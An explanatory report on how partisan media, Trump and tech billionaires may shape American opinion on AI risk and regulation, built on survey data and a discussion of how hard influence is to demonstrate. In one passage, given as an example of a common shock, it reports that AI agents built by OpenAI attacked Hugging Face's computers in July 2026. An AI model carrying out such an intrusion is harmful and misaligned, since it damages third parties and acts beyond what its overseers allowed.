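# How partisan media and technology billionaires influence public and political views on AI risk and regulation

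## Terms, actors and the difficulty of showing influence

In a March 2026 Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats wanted the government to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). The politicians, media figures and billionaires who talk most about AI are much more divided. After the heads of three leading AI companies asked for more government oversight, President Donald Trump responded on 14 September 2026 by posting that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Several of his allies in the technology industry argue that new rules would help China overtake the United States. Others on the American right want AI companies to stop and wait.

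The agreement among voters does not settle whether this quarrel changes what the public believes or what legislators do. Persuasive leaders on opposite sides should pull their supporters apart, but the quarrel may be too recent to have had that effect, or it may influence politicians but not voters. Influence can also occur without dividing people. If outlets on the left and the right both alarm their audiences, the two parties' supporters will move in the same direction.

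### Terms

The simplest measure of disagreement between two parties' supporters is the position gap, the percentage-point difference between the shares of each group that hold a given view. When a Fox News poll asked whether AI rules should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protection, a gap of six points. Polarisation is growth in that gap over time, for example from six points to twenty over two years. A twenty-point gap at a single date wouldn't be enough to show polarisation, because it might have existed since people first heard of AI.

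Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, and researchers measure it separately from disagreement on issues. A Democrat who reads Trump's posts about AI may come to like Republicans less without changing her views on AI. Survey answers can easily reflect a mix of the two. In *Trump and AI*, an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from September 2026, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, while 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. The 36-point gap in approval probably reflects feelings about Trump more than views on AI, since his overall approval in the same survey was 4% among Democrats and 77% among Republicans.

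Politicisation is the process by which an issue becomes visible, contested between political camps and important to the public. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, take three conditions for it from political science: opposed positions, intense media coverage, and resonance, which means that the public sees the issue as relevant. They call the first condition "polarization", using the word more loosely than to mean growth in the position gap. In the autumn of 2026, AI clearly had intense media coverage and had gone a good way towards resonance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, figured prominently in major races before the midterm elections. Whether AI met the condition of opposed positions is harder to judge.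 Prominent people do hold opposed positions, but Republicans disagree among themselves as well as with Democrats, and in the polling that Ortutay and Sanders cite, few Americans said that either party had an advantage in handling AI.

An elite cue is a signal of where a party, leader or other prominent figure stands on an issue, which people may use instead of studying the issue themselves. Trump's "hoax" posts are an elite cue because a Republican with no settled opinion on AI risk can adopt the president's. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points out that Trump put fears about AI on the same list as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. A supporter who already rejects everything else on the list may reject fears about AI with little need for a separate argument.

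Framing means stressing some aspects of an issue over others, so that audiences give those aspects more weight. In June 2026 the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, warned that overregulation could erase a US lead over China of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Fox Business). A viewer who accepts that frame will judge an AI law by its effect on the race with China, and may give less thought to jobs or safety. Agenda-setting means influencing which issues people think about, rather than what they think of them. Weeks of news about AI systems breaking into a company's computers could make viewers worry about losing control of AI without determining whether they want a new law.

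### What "AI risk" and "regulation" cover

A survey question about the risks of AI may concern lost jobs, misuse by criminals or hostile states, biased decisions about loans or hiring, loss of human control over AI systems, or human extinction. People can rank these risks very differently. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which does not imply any particular view on extinction. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll considered extinction a real possibility. People who fear a risk may still disagree about what to do about it. The same respondents split on whether the country should slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the danger.

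"Regulation" is, if anything, the vaguer word. It can mean that the government tests AI systems before release, that courts hold companies liable for harm afterwards, that states pass their own laws, or that Congress passes a single national law. A national law may come with preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, compared AI to a knife in a June 2026 television interview and called regulation reasonable, but wanted it aimed at particular uses, according to TechNews' *貝佐斯肯定政府監管 AI 有必要合理性,但不是從此不蓋資料中心這麼簡單* (2026). A supporter of preemption can truthfully answer "yes" when asked about federal regulation while hoping for fewer rules in total.

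The gap between the parties depends partly on how the question is worded. In one survey, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favoured "strict" government regulation, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a narrower proposal, a government-run test for AI programs that make decisions with a significant impact on people's lives. Its questionnaire compared the approach to the testing of new drugs. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats, so the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. The surveys used different samples, and wording may not explain the whole contrast, but the contrast is still a good reason to distrust any comparison over time in which the question changed.

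People who agree that AI should be regulated can also disagree about who should do it. Another Fox News poll found voters almost evenly split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%).

### The people involved and their financial interests

A small number of people recur in the evidence. Nearly all of them stand to gain or lose money from AI policy.

- Elon Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX, which in February 2026 absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. xAI had taken over the social network X the year before, as AFP's *Musk's wants to merge SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) notes, so Musk controls both an AI developer and a place where millions of people read about AI. SpaceX's stock-market listing pushed his wealth past $1 trillion on paper, according to Occhino (2026), in *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’*.
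- Marc Andreessen is a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and has lobbied for the federal government to override state AI laws.
- Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post*, which he has reportedly called his worst investment, according to Caffier (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Called Washington Post His Worst Investment*. He also co-leads Prometheus, an AI company with $12 billion in new funding, as Bleeker (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Just Raised $12 Billion*, reported.
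- Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. The company's value depends on how freely it can build and sell AI.
- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, and has the same kind of stake in it. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and OpenAI is preparing to do so in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post.
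- David Sacks spent the first year of Trump's second term as the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replies that he sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job cost him money.
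- Donald Trump has opposed most proposals to restrict AI. He has held a large stake in the company behind Truth Social, the network on which he posts about it, though Basu describes his main stake in the AI boom as his place in history.

Sacks no longer holds a White House post. In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, as his new AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). But Sacks co-chairs the president's science council, on which Andreessen also sits, and has direct access to Trump, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). He is also a media figure, as a host of the technology podcast *All-In*.

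A financial interest in AI does not predict which rules a person will want. Andreessen calls a patchwork of fifty state laws a "startup killer". Amodei, Altman and Musk have asked for federal oversight, even though their companies would bear much of the cost. Trump wondered in public why the leaders of an industry would request rules that could bankrupt them. These leaders may believe their own warnings, or expect that large companies can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot, or both. A financial interest gives people a motive to try to influence others, but it does not show that they succeed.

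### Why influence is hard to show

Self-selection is the most familiar obstacle. People tend to choose outlets that suit the opinions they already have. A channel's audience would therefore differ from the rest of the country even if nothing on the channel had ever changed a viewer's mind.

A second obstacle is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. A politician may echo what supporters already think in order to win elections, or supporters may adopt what the politician says. *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023), a study of opinion on immigration, calls these two cases "observationally equivalent", meaning that an observer sees a leader and a party in agreement either way. The same problem applies to media, since a commercial outlet has good reason to tell its audience what it wants to hear.

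The third difficulty is common shocks, events that affect everyone at once. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Journalists covered the attack, AI executives cited it in their warnings, and politicians had to respond. If public worry rose in the same weeks, the cause could be the coverage, the executives' warnings or the attack itself, and a chart of worry against news stories would look the same in each case. The distinction between the attack and accounts of it is a little artificial, because almost everyone learns of such an attack through some medium. Researchers can still hope to find out whether it mattered how an outlet told the story or who told it.

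Take a case in which all three problems arise. A survey finds that regular viewers of Fox News, the main conservative news channel, worry less about AI than regular viewers of its liberal rival MSNBC (renamed MS NOW in 2025). One reading is that Fox has reassured its viewers, or that MSNBC has frightened its own. But three other stories fit the survey equally well:

- People who trust business and dislike government rules choose Fox, and they were relaxed about AI before they switched it on.
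- Fox's producers see which segments hold the audience, and they book more guests who are optimistic about AI because the viewers already are.
- Trump calls AI risk a hoax, and his words reach Republican viewers through their phones and friends on the same day as they reach Fox's producers. Channel and viewers shift together, and neither has moved the other.

Comparing only viewers of the same party, age and education would help address the first explanation but would not rule it out, because two Republicans who choose different channels probably differ in ways that no questionnaire records.

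Influence on politicians is hard to show for the same reasons. In 2026 the White House considered a 90-day government review of advanced AI models before release, and Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected, according to Basu. The order of events suggests that the objections worked, but Trump had favoured fast AI development from the start, and presidents pick advisers who share their views, so he might have weakened the plan anyway. The effect of campaign money is also hard to show. A super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, might back legislators because they already oppose AI regulation. Their later votes against it would then not be evidence that the money influenced them.

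Different kinds of evidence overcome different obstacles to showing influence, but a single opinion survey overcomes none of them. Repeated interviews with the same people are better because they show whether viewers changed their minds before or after they changed channels, although an outside event may have caused both changes. Analyses of news content show what outlets published, and spending records show who paid whom, but neither can show that the coverage or money changed anyone's opinion or vote.

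Random assignment deals with all three problems. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly show respondents different texts and compare their answers. Random assignment removes self-selection and reverse causation, and outside events affect all the groups alike, so researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. Afrouzi and colleagues used this method to separate a leader's effect from the message's. In their experiment with more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats, some heard Barack Obama or Trump speak about immigration, while others heard an actor read the same words. Any difference between those two groups must come from the speaker.

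Such experiments are limited because they make people pay attention to a message they might never have sought out, and many measure opinions only minutes later. Field studies are closer to ordinary life. Researchers can pay viewers of one channel to watch another for some weeks, or change what appears in the social media feeds of randomly chosen users. They can also look for cases where some towns received a channel and others did not, by accident and for reasons unrelated to local politics. These designs are expensive or depend on luck, and a comparison between towns is convincing only if they were alike beforehand.

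## What surveys show about party differences on AI risk and regulation

How much Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI depends on what pollsters ask. Supporters of the two parties worry about AI to a similar degree, and most want some regulation. But they differ by 20 points or more on how fast AI is developing, whether the government has done enough to regulate it, and how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI. Few pollsters have repeated a question often enough to show whether these gaps are growing.

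### Concern about AI

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has the most useful record of how the parties' views have changed. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021 Republicans were more worried than Democrats by about 15 points, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

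The gap between the parties' levels of concern about AI has narrowed from 15 points to one. Democrats' concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while Republicans' concern fell after 2023. If these trends continue, the gap may reopen with Democrats as the more concerned party.

When Pew asked the question again in June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks these answers down by age but not by party. The share who were more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, but party views may still have shifted. Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans' concern fell by nine points and Democrats' rose by five, while the national figure barely moved.

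A wording change complicates comparisons between 2021 and later years. In 2021 the question opened by describing AI as computer programs designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, according to the question list from Pew Research Center (2026). Pew dropped the description in 2022, and the share of concerned Americans went from 37% to 38%, so the new wording probably had little effect. The share rose to 52% between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

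Other surveys from 2026 suggest that Democrats have become the more pessimistic party. In February, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). Pew interviewed more than 2,200 people in each group, so the six-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 citizens and found a gap twice as large, with 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expecting a negative impact (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Annenberg asked about the United States over the next ten years, while Pew asked about society over 20. Thinking about the country's near future may remind people of its current president, which would widen the gap between the parties, but the two surveys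 alone can't confirm that.

Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to expect economic harm from AI. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans thought AI would harm the economy, and 45% and 29% thought it would negatively affect household utility costs. Similar shares, 56% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans, expected it to benefit medical research. Among employed people, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The gap was smaller in an Axios-Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt their career opportunities and wages. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans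 expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

Republicans and Democrats differ more over who will gain and lose from AI than they did on Pew's broad 2025 question about concern and excitement. Experience with the technology doesn't obviously explain this, since Pew's February survey found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots.

Among survey questions about worry, the party gap is widest on the speed of AI development. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A Fox News poll of registered voters also found Democrats more likely than Republicans to call the pace too fast. The 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll is larger than any Pew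 has reported on its own question. The reason may be that calling the pace too fast is close to asking for a slowdown, which Trump opposes, whereas people can be concerned about AI and still want companies to press on.

AP-NORC interviewed people between 24 and 28 September, at least ten days after Trump called the danger a hoax. Labow gives no earlier answers to the same question, so it is unclear whether Trump influenced the Republican figure, and the gap may be older than his posts. 54% of Republicans still disagreed with him about the pace.

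### Support for rules

Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties chose "too little", 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Republicans were more likely to choose "about the right amount", at 39% compared with 14% of Democrats. Few in either party chose "too much", 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats.

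Some of that gap probably comes from the word "government", because Trump was president when Annenberg asked. Democrats could say "too little" to criticise him, and Republicans could say "about the right amount" to defend him, without having thought much about AI. Questions that leave out the government's record tend to produce smaller gaps, such as the five points in the Vanderbilt poll and the six in the May 2026 Fox News poll on protection and innovation.

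The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump beat in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than him in eight policy areas. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points. The centre presents this as a sign of how little AI has polarised, since the gap was the smallest of the eight and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. However, the gap on the cost of prescription drugs was only one point larger than the gap on AI. AI stood out more clearly for the share of respondents who thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, which was 24%, the largest for any of the eight areas. Still, a 65-point gap on an issue with few settled party positions suggests that most partisans answered based on their opinion of Trump and Harris.

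Support for some kind of action is broad. In the Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies. Broad principles could mean very little law, though, so the combined figure is better evidence that Trump's voters reject a hands-off approach than of what regulation they would accept.

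Preemption is one of the main disputes in Washington, but it has no clear counterpart in public opinion. Asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 57% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans in the Annenberg survey chose the federal government. In each party, 15% chose the states, and the rest, 28% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, were not sure. Republicans showed little sign of their party's traditional support for states' rights. Preferring federal leadership is also not the same as supporting preemption, because a person can want Congress to go first and still want states to be free to add their own rules.

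### What people would give up for safety

Republicans and Democrats share concerns about AI, but they disagree most clearly when survey questions involve other countries. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, while 14% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats called it not too important or not at all important. Ortutay and Sanders reported a similar pattern in an AP-NORC poll on what the government's priorities should be. Large majorities of both parties wanted to keep AI under human control and protect workers, but Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competing with countries like China, and Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm.

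People who argue that regulation would make America lose its lead in AI assume that it has one, but most Americans don't share that assumption. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Republicans were a little more likely to put the United States ahead (17%), but more of them chose China (30%). A voter who thinks America is already behind might be more eager to speed up or less impressed by warnings about losing a lead, and the survey doesn't show which.

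Pollsters have also put the choice directly, with results that vary a good deal:

- In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks to rapid development that keeps the country ahead of rivals like China. Majorities of every group agreed, though Republicans were likelier than Democrats to choose speed, according to Fox News.
- In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose when stricter rules might mean losing the lead to China. A majority still chose stricter rules, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them.
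- In Politico's September 2026 poll, where respondents split over slowing down at the risk of falling behind, Trump's voters were particularly inclined to put keeping the lead first, according to Goddard.

Opinion may have hardened against slowing down between December and September, but the difference in question wording is a simpler explanation. The Fox question mentioned no downside to the careful option, so respondents could choose it and assume that America would stay ahead anyway. Politico's question presented falling behind as a possible result of caution. Change Research's question did too, but a majority still favored stricter rules, so mentioning that risk can't fully explain the difference. People may find "stricter rules" easier to accept than "slowing down".

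Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination and about 6 in 10 Republicans chose acting independently, according to Balara, even though neither option mentioned a drawback. Americans were arguing about alliances and international bodies long before ChatGPT, and the answers may reflect those older opinions. If so, the gap could exist without any influence from coverage of AI or billionaires' remarks.

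The table sets the main questions side by side.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop, June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI will be negative for society (Pew Research Center, February 2026) | 43% | 37% | 6 |
| AI will be negative for the US (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026) | 47% | 35% | 12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
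| Rules should put the public before innovation (Balara, May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Coordinate with other countries (Balara, May 2026) | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| US lead in AI extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |

On some of these questions, age divides Americans more than party does. In Pew's June survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over but only 26% of those under 30 thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, a gap of 30 points compared with 20 between the parties. When Fox asked voters about AI, 88% of the oldest and 66% of the youngest put protecting the public ahead of innovation, which was also a wider gap than the one between the parties. Older Americans are therefore keener than the young on both protecting the public and staying ahead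 in AI.

### How firm the agreement is

Some of the strongest claims of consensus come from organisations that want more regulation. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, headed one part of its June 2026 report, *The AI Safety Majority*, "Partisan differences are negligible". Most of the survey's questions paired a policy with the strongest objection to it, and the institute tried several framings of some questions. Both steps make it harder to get a result through loaded wording alone.

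The sample is a bigger problem than the wording. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a June poll with the same full-sample margin of error (4.2 points), lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. With groups of that size, the margin is about seven points for each party and about ten for the difference between them. Such a poll could easily show almost no gap when the real one was eight points. "Negligible" is also hard to reconcile with the gaps of more than 20 points that Annenberg and AP-NORC found on other questions.

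Evidence for the consensus doesn't come only from advocates. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly ran a poll for Fox News, whose audience leans conservative, and found overwhelming support for putting the public first. The Program for Public Consultation's result on government testing of AI is further evidence of consensus. Sponsors probably influence which questions are asked more than how people answer. Groups that oppose regulation have good reason to focus on whether Americans would accept falling behind China, a question that groups favoring regulation have little reason to ask.

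The answer options in a poll can create or remove a party divide. When Fox News asked in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, respondents overwhelmingly picked one or the other, and 84% of Republicans picked their own. When AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted neither party or both equally, only about half of each party's supporters picked their own. The polls were five months apart and used different samples, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many partisans pick their own party only when pressed to choose.

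Many Americans have not thought about these questions for long. A third of the Annenberg respondents had no view on whether federal or state government should lead, and a third of Pew's couldn't say which country was ahead in AI. In Pew's February survey, only 48% of adults had heard a lot about AI. People without firm opinions tend to react to whatever consideration a question raises, which helps explain why support for caution varies so much with the wording. Trusted politicians and broadcasters should also find these people the easiest to persuade, so the present agreement could be fragile.

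Three-quarters of voters called AI regulation urgent, but they were asked about it alone. Most people will call a serious-sounding problem urgent when they don't have to rank it against anything, so this result doesn't show how much AI regulation matters to voters compared with other issues. To learn whether AI could change a vote, a pollster would need to ask voters to compare it with inflation, immigration and health care.

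The Annenberg results suggest that people who support AI regulation won't necessarily vote for it. Among Republicans, 53% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 8% thought Harris would have done a better job than Trump. So at least 45% of Republicans wanted more regulation but didn't think Harris would have improved on Trump. They may have expected no more from her, disliked the sort of rules she would have written, or been unwilling to give a Democrat credit for anything. Whatever the reason, Republican politicians who oppose regulation seem to run little risk of losing these voters to Democrats, though a challenge from another Republican might worry them more.

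Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. He argues from the same survey that either party could gain by persuading the public that it has the right approach, because neither has yet done so. That is plausible for independents, 72% of whom wanted more regulation and 31% of whom saw no difference between Harris and Trump on the issue. But these figures are rough, because Annenberg counted independents who lean towards a party as partisans, which left only 115 in the sample.

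### Whether the parties are moving apart

Almost all of these polls measure opinion at a single point in time. Apart from Pew's series, the best evidence of change comes from a daily survey run by Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, and reported in *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026). Since 18 April 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 new people a day through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person rates their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, scored from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

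Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily estimates to 0.46 in the last 30. Jones estimates that it rose until about April 2025 and then dropped by roughly one scale point a year. In Jones's monthly averages, Republican support overtook Democratic support in December 2024 and has remained higher since. The difference between the parties' rates of change was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

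The parties' views crossed just after Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress, which suggests a political explanation. Jones suggests that partisans may be happier to see a powerful technology develop when their own side controls the government. Confidence in regulators reversed in the same way. In 2024, Democrats were less likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, but in 2026 they were more likely to doubt it, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Jones offers two other possibilities, that Republicans liked the growing commercial use of AI and that Democrats disliked its growing association with Elon Musk. If Democrats were reacting to Musk, a billionaire would have influenced opinion by putting people off. The data can't separate these explanations, because the election,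 Musk's prominence and the spread of commercial AI all came at about the same time. Trump's "hoax" posts can't have started the change, because they came 21 months after the parties crossed, but they could have added to it.

The project surveys eleven people a day, or about 330 a month, and fewer than that in each party, so any single month's estimate is imprecise. Its respondents take surveys for money on a website, so they are not a random sample of Americans and may be more comfortable with technology than most. Jones also interviews different people each day, so it is possible that few individuals changed their minds. If voters who were enthusiastic about AI moved to the Republican Party around the 2024 election, average Republican support would have risen without anyone changing their view of AI.

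None of these problems is likely to have created the reversal by itself, and Pew's much better samples show a compatible shift, with Republicans the more concerned party in 2023 but no longer by June 2025. It is therefore fairly likely that the parties have begun to polarise over whether AI development should continue, with Republicans now more supportive. Jones expects party, age and sex to predict people's views better over the following year than over the last, and warns that AI could become a partisan issue, as climate science did. For now the divide is much milder than the one over climate science. Average support among the whole public was falling in the same period, so national unease can grow even as the party gap widens.

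There is as yet no good evidence that the parties have polarised on general support for AI regulation. Change Research asked similar questions in March 2025 and April 2026. In the first survey, majorities of every party preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally, according to Swartz. The second asked about ceding the lead to China instead, and more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them. Republican support may have slipped from a majority to a plurality, but the change of wording could account for any decline, since losing the lead to China is a more alarming prospect than lost competitiveness.

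The party gaps over American leadership, international coordination and the pace of AI development are already wide enough to matter in politics. They may have grown since Trump returned to office, or they may have existed since pollsters first asked. AP-NORC can ask about the pace again to see whether 54% of Republicans still think it is too fast, but it first asked that question after Trump's posts, so its data can't show what Republicans thought before them.

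## Whom the public trusts to manage AI

By June 2025 Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI, but they differed on whom they trusted to regulate it. In a March survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. More Democrats (54%) than Republicans (33%) trusted the European Union to do so. The parties were closest on China, which 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted.

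A politician or broadcaster might change whom people want to manage AI without changing how much they fear it. Questions about how worried people are would not measure this influence.

### Trust in the government of the day

The obvious explanation for the 18-point gap is that people trust a government run by their own party. Trump had been back in office for two months when Pew asked the question. If that is right, Democrats should have been more confident than Republicans under Joe Biden.

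Pew has figures from both presidencies, although for a slightly different question. In 2024 and again in February 2026, it asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table gives the shares with little or no confidence, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Little or no confidence in | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) | Change |
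|---|---|---|---|
| US government, among Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| US government, among Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| US companies, among Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| US companies, among Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

Republicans and Democrats have switched places on who doubts the government more, which fits the idea that people trust their own side. A lasting conservative suspicion of government regulation can't explain the switch, because Republicans would then have remained the more doubtful party.

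Party control doesn't fully explain these views, though. Even with their own party in power, most partisans doubted the government (54% of Democrats under Biden and 61% of Republicans under Trump). Democrats' views also shifted more than twice as much as Republicans'. Policy may be part of the reason, since Democrats who want strict rules have grounds to doubt that Trump's administration will regulate effectively, whatever they think of him personally. Doubt may also have grown in both parties as AI advanced, which would have added to the Democratic rise and offset some of the Republican fall. Two surveys aren't enough to determine how much of the 20 points each cause explains.

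The March 2025 survey is not comparable with this series because it asked about trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI, which patriotic respondents may find easier to affirm than confidence in the federal government. In that survey, 38% of Republicans distrusted the U.S. to regulate AI, far fewer than the 61% who lacked confidence in the federal government in 2026.

In other countries too, supporters of the governing party tend to have more trust in their country to regulate AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported on surveys in 25 countries, most of them from the first four months of 2025. In the median country, 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and was 44% in the United States. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party or coalition were more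 likely to trust their country on AI than other people were, though in a handful the comparison is less secure because opponents of the government were less likely to answer. Some of these governments were on the left and others on the right, so the pattern is hard to attribute to a single ideology.

Ideology matters more when people judge a foreign government. In 15 countries, including the United States, people on the right trusted the US to regulate AI more than people on the left did. The gap was widest in Australia, at 38 points (53% of the right and 15% of the left), compared with 25 points between American conservatives and liberals. In Turkey, the left trusted the US more, by 14 points. Trust in the EU tends to be higher on the left. Among Germans with a favourable view of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany, 43% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of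 those with an unfavourable view.

Few of these respondents can have known much about American or European AI law, so they were probably giving their general opinion of the US or the EU. In every foreign country surveyed, people who viewed the United States favourably were more likely to trust it on AI. In Turkey, 57% of those who viewed it favourably did so, compared with 12% of those who did not. Pew did most of the interviews after Trump's inauguration, so an Australian asked about "the U.S." was probably thinking of him. It is reasonable to guess that people on the left abroad would have trusted a Biden administration more, but the survey has no earlier round to test this.

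### Companies and the people who run them

Opinion of AI companies split by party between 2024 and 2026, even though elections don't change who controls them. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to doubt the companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 percentage points more likely to doubt them. The share of all adults with doubts was 59% in both years.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, shows a similar split for individual firms. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, while Anthropic's was one point. The ten highest-rated companies had an average gap of 2.3 points, much smaller than OpenAI's, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation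 Rankings* (2026). Harris calculates each score from several ratings, so the points are not percentages of people.

Harris collected the scores from 18,523 Americans in February and March 2026. Each person rated three companies they already knew, and about 325 people rated each company, according to Axios (2026). That probably leaves 100 to 150 people from each party per company. In samples that small, chance can easily create or hide a gap of a few points, but a gap of 12 is less likely to be due to chance. Harris also changed its scoring in 2026, adding relevance and removing attributes including innovation and values. Overall company scores moved by only 0.1 points on average, but the gap between the parties could have changed more for a particular company.

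Anthropic's one-point gap is hard to interpret. John Gerzema, Harris's chief executive, says that AI firms other than Anthropic have shifted to the right. But Anthropic entered the poll only in 2026, as The Washington Times notes, so there is no earlier score to show whether it shifted. The company's dispute with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models may have won over some Democrats whom other AI firms had lost. It may also be that Republicans and Democrats who follow AI closely enough to rate Anthropic agree with each other more than the two parties do at large. Only 6% of adults used its chatbot in Pew's February survey, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Caltech researchers also found sizeable party gaps in awareness of AI companies, but no major ones for older technology firms such as Google and Apple.

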